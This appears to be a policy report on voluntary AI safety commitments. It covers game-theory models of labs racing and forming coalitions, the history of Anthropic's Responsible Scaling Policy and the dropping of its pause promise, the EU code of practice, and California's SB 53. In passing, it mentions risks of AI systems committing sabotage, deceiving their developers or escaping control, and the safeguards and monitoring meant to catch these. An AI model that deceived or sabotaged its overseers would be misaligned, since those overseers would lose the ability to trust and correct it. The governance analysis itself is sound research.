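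The history of oil tanker rules suggests what a deeper agreement needs. For more than twenty years, tankers routinely ignored international limits on discharging oil at sea. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which an inspector could check in port. A ship without the right certificate could be detained, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. Scholars on the other side of the debate had credited the visibility of the equipment, while Downs and colleagues stress the detentions. Both probably mattered, because inspectors can punish only the violations they can see.

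METR's count of the Seoul frameworks is consistent with companies choosing easier commitments. More of the frameworks had a process for updates, which requires very little of a company, than had conditions for halting development.

### A few companies or all of them

If a demanding promise needs strong incentives, countries can make it only with rivals who are likely to keep it. Downs and colleagues suggest this may be why many demanding agreements have few members. A small group can set and enforce a higher standard, and the benefit may outweigh the loss of the countries it leaves out. Downs and colleagues add that they do not know whether countries have to choose between a demanding agreement and one with many members.

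The political scientist David Victor has argued for starting climate cooperation in small groups of the countries that matter most. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that regional environmental problems are easier to solve than global ones because they involve fewer countries, and because neighbours deal with one another often enough to return favours and punish breaches. The leading AI developers are also few, and they watch one another closely.

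The example of the six laboratories also gives a reason to prefer a broad agreement. If three members each do 3 units of effort and three outsiders each do 1, the total is 12, the same as when all six do 2. But the total cost is 15 under the narrow agreement and 12 under the broad one, because each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before. The broad agreement also treats all six laboratories alike, whereas under the narrow one each outsider gets 11.5 and each member 7.5.

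Outsiders may also do more harm than in the model, where an outsider's effort stays at 1 whatever the members do. Barrett notes that when damage from pollution rises steeply, countries may respond to other countries' cuts by making fewer of their own. An AI company outside a coalition could likewise use its rivals' delays to win their customers, and might reduce its testing to do so faster.

Starting with a small coalition makes most sense if it can grow later. In the six-laboratory model it can't, because joining becomes less attractive as the coalition gets larger. A fourth laboratory would lose 1.5 by joining, a fifth 4 and a sixth 7.5. Existing members therefore need some way to put laboratories that stay out at a disadvantage.

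William Nordhaus, an economist, proposed a "climate club" whose members would cut emissions and charge a tariff on imports from countries outside the club. In the six-laboratory model, a penalty of 1.5 on every outsider would hold a coalition of four together, 4 would hold five, and 7.5 would hold all six. This assumes that imposing the penalty leaves members no worse off. Barrett points out that penalties on outsiders can turn the decision to join into a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. But members may still be tempted to do less than they promised.

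The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries that have not joined and gives money to developing countries that have. The IPCC reports that many scholars see this combination as a major reason nearly every country joined. Downs and colleagues give the treaty less credit, citing research that found it mainly formalized cuts polluters were already willing to make. Both accounts could be partly true, since trade restrictions can bring in reluctant countries even if the leading members would have made their cuts anyway.

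Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. AI companies would also have trouble finding something to withhold. They could refuse to share warnings about security flaws or dangerous capabilities, but that would make the outsiders' models less safe. If they instead cut off a rival's access to chips or customers, they could break competition law, which exists partly to prevent the kind of cartel that d'Aspremont and colleagues modelled. A government or a large group of customers could impose a penalty more easily, for example by buying only from members.

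Barrett proposes replacing a single climate agreement with separate but linked agreements on individual gases. AI companies could similarly make one agreement on test reports, another on protecting model weights and a third on pausing. A company that would never agree to pause could still join the other two, and each agreement could have the members and penalties that suited it. Under a single agreement, the most reluctant company that the others want to include can hold down the standard for everything.

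### Where the model fits AI badly

The figure of three members depends on the model's formulas for costs and benefits, and FAO lists several other versions with different formulas. In one, where each additional unit of effort costs the same, no country joins. In another, the coalition can range from no countries to all of them, but when there are many countries, a large coalition forms only if cooperation would achieve little. The general lesson that large groups struggle to achieve much is therefore more reliable than any particular number.

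Real laboratories also differ from one another. One with a strong reputation to protect may gain more from joint safety work than a newcomer, and would then join more readily. FAO notes that such differences make it easier to see how a coalition might form, although they can also produce more than one stable result.

A more serious mismatch is that the model adds every laboratory's effort together. This is reasonable for shared safety research, where one laboratory's findings help the rest. But if the main danger is a single catastrophic accident, safety may depend mostly on the least careful laboratory. Suppose each laboratory receives six times the lowest effort of any of them, minus its own costs. When all six choose 6, each still gets 18. No laboratory gains by leaving, because one that drops to 1 reduces everyone's safety, including its own, and now gets only 5.5.

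This version is an assurance game, in which all six laboratories staying at 1 is also stable, since a laboratory that raised its effort alone would achieve nothing and be worse off. A small coalition would help little, because one careless outsider could cancel its members' work.

Both versions also leave out the race itself. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who compete in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. When the prize can be won soon, the result depends on the speed advantage *s* from ignoring safety and the probability *p* of disaster for a developer who always ignores it.

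If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the model has three zones.

- Below a risk of 33 per cent (1 − 1/*s*), developers are careless, and on average they earn more than they would if all were careful.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would earn more if all were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- Above 78 per cent (1 − 1/(3*s*)), carefulness spreads without any regulation.

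The middle zone contains both games that matter for voluntary promises. In the table below, the winner gets a prize of 10, or the two developers split it if they finish together. Careless developers' winnings are multiplied by 1.5 to reflect their speed, then reduced to reflect the risk of disaster.

| Developer's choice | Payoff if rival is careful | Payoff if rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 |
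| Careless, 60% risk | 6 | 3 |
| Careless, 70% risk | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Careless, 80% risk | 3 | 1.5 |

At a risk of 60 per cent, carelessness is the better choice whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 per cent it is an assurance game, because care is the better choice if the rival is also careful. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless can expect 3.4 from carelessness and 2.5 from care, so carelessness still spreads. At 80 per cent, care is the better choice even for a developer that is equally unsure. A credible promise could therefore change behaviour between about 67 and 78 per cent, without any penalty for breaking it, by convincing each developer that the other will be careful.

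These risks are far higher than most companies would admit to taking. The comparison between zones counts what developers earn, so a level of risk that is acceptable to them may be unacceptable to everyone else. In a long race, where the prize is distant and developers depend mainly on what they earn along the way, Han and colleagues found that careful strategies do much better, including one that starts carefully and then copies the rival's last move. This agrees with the detection formula, in which restraint is easier for companies that expect to keep competing for a long time.

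A later study, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), offers some support for starting with a few influential companies. It placed developers in networks where a few had many competitors and most had only a few. Carelessness became much less common than when everyone competed with everyone else, and the results suggest that persuading a well-connected minority could shift the rest. But the simulations had at least 100 developers, each with about four competitors on average. The handful of companies at the frontier all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model of Han and colleagues, where the advantage of having a well-connected minority disappears.

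## Anthropic's pause commitment, from adoption in 2023 to withdrawal in 2026

If one laboratory stops work while its rivals continue, it alone bears the losses. Anthropic nevertheless promised in September 2023 to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, whether or not other companies did the same. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never paused under it.

### The 2023 policy

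Anthropic (2023) made the promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

| Level | What the models can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
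| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2) | Security against opportunistic thieves; ordinary release practices such as model cards |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of acting autonomously | Security that most criminals could not defeat; expert red-teaming before release |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

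Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean a model directly causing something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would always know the next threshold in advance.

Anthropic had to have security measures ready before training an ASL-3 model and protections against misuse ready before releasing one. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

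To avoid crossing a safety threshold unnoticed, Anthropic planned to test a model every three months, and also whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests had to detect warning signs at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should detect warning signs from 100 units. A model that shows none at 99 units would be tested again at 396, which would reveal the problem while the model is still well below 600.

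If a test gave a warning and the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the tests proved too cautious, it could write new ones and resume. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards for that level were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

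Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But its own staff would judge the test results, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic wrote that it expected most changes to be "incremental".

### Revisions before the first ASL-3 model

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog of every revision. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold margin, saying that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. A model with an early ability to replicate autonomously would now undergo more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.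 Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

These changes left the central promise in place. The opening summary of version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic made two more changes just before it first needed ASL-3 safeguards. On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, it withdrew the promise to define each level before reaching the one below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May, in version 2.2, it narrowed the range of threats that the ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now excluded all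 sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to get round a public model's safeguards than to steal one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise such policies with METR in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff had disagreed about what the security standard required. He thinks that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard even without some of its most demanding security work.

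Both explanations are plausible. But because Anthropic relaxed the requirement eight days before it applied, the episode doesn't show whether the company would have delayed a model to meet it.

### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought every frontier developer should do.

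| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
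| Opportunities for AI systems to commit sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, monitoring and risks | Make a strong argument that they won't commit sabotage leading to catastrophe |
| Automated AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests | Make a strong argument that covers states, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

The measures in the middle column involve substantial work, but none requires Anthropic to stop at any threshold. Protection against theft by states, which the old policy was generally understood to require at higher levels, now appears only in the recommendations. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

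In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. They also found that it had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why.

Anthropic added two kinds of document, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the benefits justify the risk. The Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress towards these goals and describes them as "not hard commitments".

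The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a Risk Report justifies going ahead. If their case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Trust must also approve it. An outside review is required only if the public version of the report leaves out important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research.

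### Escape clauses about rivals

An escape clause lets a company lower its effort if, for example, a rival does not match it. Karnofsky quotes one that METR suggested when it introduced such policies in 2023. Under that clause, a developer could continue if others' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

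Anthropic's first clause was narrower. Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but it would act only in consultation with governments. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, called this a "narrow case". Competition from an ordinary commercial rival would not have qualified. In a footnote about what counted as dangerous, Anthropic also ruled out using competitors' models as an excuse, writing that if those models posed a risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

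The second version had a much broader clause, which Williams and Freund quote in part. It applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because it would be adding little to the risk. If it did, it would admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

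OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that this has happened and announcing the change. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind set fewer conditions in the Frontier Safety Framework it published in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

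In an appendix to version 3.0, "Commitments Related to Competitors", Anthropic reversed the arrangement. Instead of stating when it may do less, it states when it will do more:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
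- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The difference is easiest to see for a model that can automate AI research before its safeguards are ready.

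| Situation | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A rival is at the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Nobody knows how good the rivals' safeguards are | Pause | No promise to delay |

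The last row probably matters most, because companies rarely know much about one another's unreleased models and security. Under version 2, Anthropic needed evidence that a rival was being careless before it could relax, but under version 3.0, unless it is clearly ahead, it has to wait only if it has evidence that every close rival is being careful.

The default would matter even more if every company adopted the same clause. Under version 2's wording, all of them would start with strong safeguards, so the first to reach a threshold would have trouble finding a careless rival to blame, although companies that reached it at about the same time could blame each other. Version 3.0's wording would require a company in a close race to hold back only after all the others had shown that they were safe, so each could wait for the others to do so first, as in the assurance game.

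Karnofsky describes the current appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a robust solution to a coordination problem, and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small. He argues that a firmer promise to pause without proof of what rivals are doing could commit Anthropic to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months.

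| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and requires its approval of the reviewers |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Redefines automated AI research again; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction; gives fewer employees the full Risk Report |

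Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight. The change to the weapons threshold made it easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. Anthropic lowered the required level of harm from "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 to harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But a model must now replace scarce human experts, whereas before it only had to help an attacker significantly.

The two changes to the automated-research threshold have wider effects, because the promises to delay and the compulsory outside review both depend on whether a model is "highly capable", and a model counts as such only if it crosses that threshold. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold was crossed if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers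 and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress reached twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation. Version 3.4 added to the second test that progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed significantly.

Suppose progress on some measure once reached 10 points a year, would now have slowed to 6 without AI's help, and is running at 12 with it. This meets the test in version 3.1, because 12 is twice the expected 6. It fails the test in version 3.4, which would also require a rate of 20, twice the earlier 10. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady overall progress is weak evidence of it. This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but under it AI could be doing half the work of advancing the field before Anthropic's promises to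 delay take effect.

Version 3.4 also weakened an internal check. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance, partly so that they could object if the public version left out too much. It now promises to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

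Anthropic published the first Risk Report and Roadmap on time, alongside version 3.0. Karnofsky wrote that an outside review of the report was already under way, although the policy did not yet require one. The second report was due by late August 2026, and an outside review of whether Anthropic has followed its procedures is due about once a year. Both schedules are easy to check, unlike the old promise to stop at a danger level that Anthropic judged for itself.

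### Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing the promise

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

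This is the free-rider problem, and Anthropic is right that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. But Anthropic also assumes that the world is safer with it at the frontier, and it has a commercial interest in staying there. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So no rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, and it already had an escape clause if that happened.

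Karnofsky puts more weight on the old policy's effects inside the company. He credits it with partial success in protecting models against jailbreaks that might help someone build a weapon. This required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much without a public target. He is unsure whether the goal was worth the effort. The policy also led to more investment in security, but it may have drawn effort away from mundane improvements.

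Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher levels within two years, and the company would then need to protect its weights from states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way of doing this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had reached one of these levels could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards would be ready, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

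This is valuable evidence, because companies seldom admit to such pressure. It also suggests that promises to stop at a threshold have a general weakness, since a harsher consequence gives the company a stronger incentive to find that it has not reached the threshold. Dropping the consequence is one remedy, but another would be to let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic still makes that decision for the automated-research threshold, so some of the old incentive remains.

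Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would work as an alarm. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in this "grey zone" would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund partly disagree. They think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted collective action, though neither their prediction nor Karnofsky's has been tested.

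### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic followed its own rules in the sense that the policy had always allowed revisions, and the company announced the change, explained it and obtained the board's approval. In the terms used for the other cases, the withdrawal was an exit from the pause commitment and a weakening of the wider policy, not a defection. Critics base their case on how the company had presented the promise.

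thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collects much of the evidence. When someone complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company's commitment was plain and quoted it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Anthropic had also told the British government, in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", and that the pause commitment was perhaps its most notable feature.

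Hubinger answered in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong that he had claimed only that the text made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the condition at any time. Both describe the document accurately. But a reader in 2023 who saw "commit" in bold type, and an exception only for an extreme emergency, had good reason to expect more than a statement of current plans.

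Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding unilateral promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that the early text and many employees' statements had conveyed "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the company now holds. He called this poor judgement and said he was among those who had acted poorly.

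The timing strengthens the criticism. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 in the following three months, and the summary of version 2.2 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. For a year, outsiders relied on a promise that people inside the company were already discussing replacing, although the change was only a proposal until the board approved it, which thezvi reports happened shortly before its release.

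It is less clear how much harm this did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and make the case for voluntary rules when governments might have considered stricter ones. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed its effect on regulation. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. He is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

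### Whether an honest weaker promise is better

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first, but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the third, and conclude that admitting real constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

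Many critics agree at least that if Anthropic was not going to pause, it did well to admit this early. A false promise can mislead governments into thinking that a danger is under control. Karnofsky similarly argues that regulators may now see that they can't leave safety to the companies. He also thinks people work harder towards targets they can reach, and compares this to a runner who does better by chasing a personal best than a world record.

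The argument holds only if Anthropic would not have kept the stronger promise, and that was up to Anthropic. Any company could justify dropping a burdensome commitment by announcing that it would not have honoured it. Public anger is one of the few penalties that can hold a company to its word, and promises would become even weaker if companies could avoid that anger by being honest about breaking them. thezvi therefore gives Anthropic credit for candour but still thinks it should lose trust for breaking the promise.

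Anthropic also had more than three options. Karnofsky considered leaving the old policy in place and introducing the new one only if Anthropic had to invoke the escape clause. He says this would not obviously have been wrong, but it would have left staff with two conflicting plans, and a last-minute change would have looked worse to rivals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises it could keep, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while others continued, so competition is a weaker explanation for leaving them out.

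They also think Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation, because if one company cannot safely stop alone, only a rule that binds its rivals will solve the problem. Karnofsky agrees that voluntary policies can't keep risks low by themselves, but says sufficient regulation does not look likely. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early argument for such policies, had already warned that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

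Version 3.0 recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. It also requires Anthropic to report what it has done to encourage regulation if the company relies on a marginal-risk argument. In GovAI's assessment, Williams and Freund still found that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required. Their assessment came before Amodei publicly called in September 2026 for all frontier developers to slow down.

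### Whether other companies followed

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that, by the summer of 2026, other leading developers had also retreated from promises to pause.

That finding does not show that Anthropic caused the retreat. Google and xAI had already made their frameworks vaguer in 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour about a year before Anthropic withdrew its promise. Anthropic may have been following its competitors as much as leading them. Its decision could still have made later retreats easier, because a company under criticism could now point out that the laboratory with the strongest public promise to pause had withdrawn it.

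Karnofsky thinks this matters little, because he does not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own under such a policy. He hopes competitors will copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, and that public comparison will then push them to match the best. In that case, competition would improve companies' risk disclosures, but each company would still decide whether to accept those risks.

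## The EU code of practice and state laws: when law stands behind a promise

Anthropic could withdraw its pause commitment because it was free to change its own policy. By then, however, legislators had begun to attach legal duties to such promises. The EU has regulated developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and California has required the largest developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026.

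### How the EU code works

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for every company that provides a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) in Europe. Each provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

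The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Providers that sign can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

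A provider that doesn't sign the code has to prove its compliance with the AI Act by other means, whereas a company that stayed out of the Seoul commitments had no obligations under them. In the model of six laboratories, outsiders did best because they benefited from the members' efforts without matching them. The AI Act removes much of that advantage, at least for companies that want to sell in Europe, because they have the same legal duties whether or not they sign.

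### Who signed

About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

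Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. If it did go far beyond the Act, a company could comply with the law more cheaply by not signing, as long as it could convince the regulator that it complied.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its signature is weak evidence of enthusiasm even for the chapter it accepted, since in the following month it published the final safety framework that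 left out its draft's capability thresholds.

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Meta was still not on the list. Accexible was on the list in April but not in September, so at least one small signatory seems to have left. The large American developers that signed in 2025 all remained.

### What the Commission can do

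The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on model providers only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines. Article 101 of the Act caps those fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information late that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Some covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients of these, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of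 the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

Companies that stay outside the code can therefore still face questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. If he is right, the AI Office is using the code to judge even companies that rejected it.

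Signing the code does not protect companies from scrutiny either. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The groups warned that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. Until the Commission does so, it will be unclear how much the threat of a fine changes what companies do.

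### Frameworks that states can enforce

California took a different approach in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, security for model weights and the use of outside assessors, but the company decides what to promise on each.

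If a company promises in its safety framework to give outside testers four weeks with every new model, SB 53 requires it to do so. If it writes only that it "may" consult outside testers, it doesn't have to. It can also shorten a promised four weeks to one, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore lets a company weaken its framework openly but forbids it to do so silently, as Google and xAI were accused of doing in 2025.

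A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it makes the model available to others. The Seoul commitments did not clearly forbid Google's three-week delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but such a delay would be much harder to defend under this rule.

Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over violations, although employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting dangers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A California State Assembly document lists several amendments to the bill, including one that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and one that exempted false statements a company made reasonably and in good faith.

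New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and likewise requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

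These state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, called the order "outrageous" (*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

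OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its argument depended on how to read the framework. OpenAI conceded in the model's system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal use of a High-risk model required the safeguards. It had meant to require them only when such a model could also work independently over long periods, which it called long-range autonomy. It had found no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

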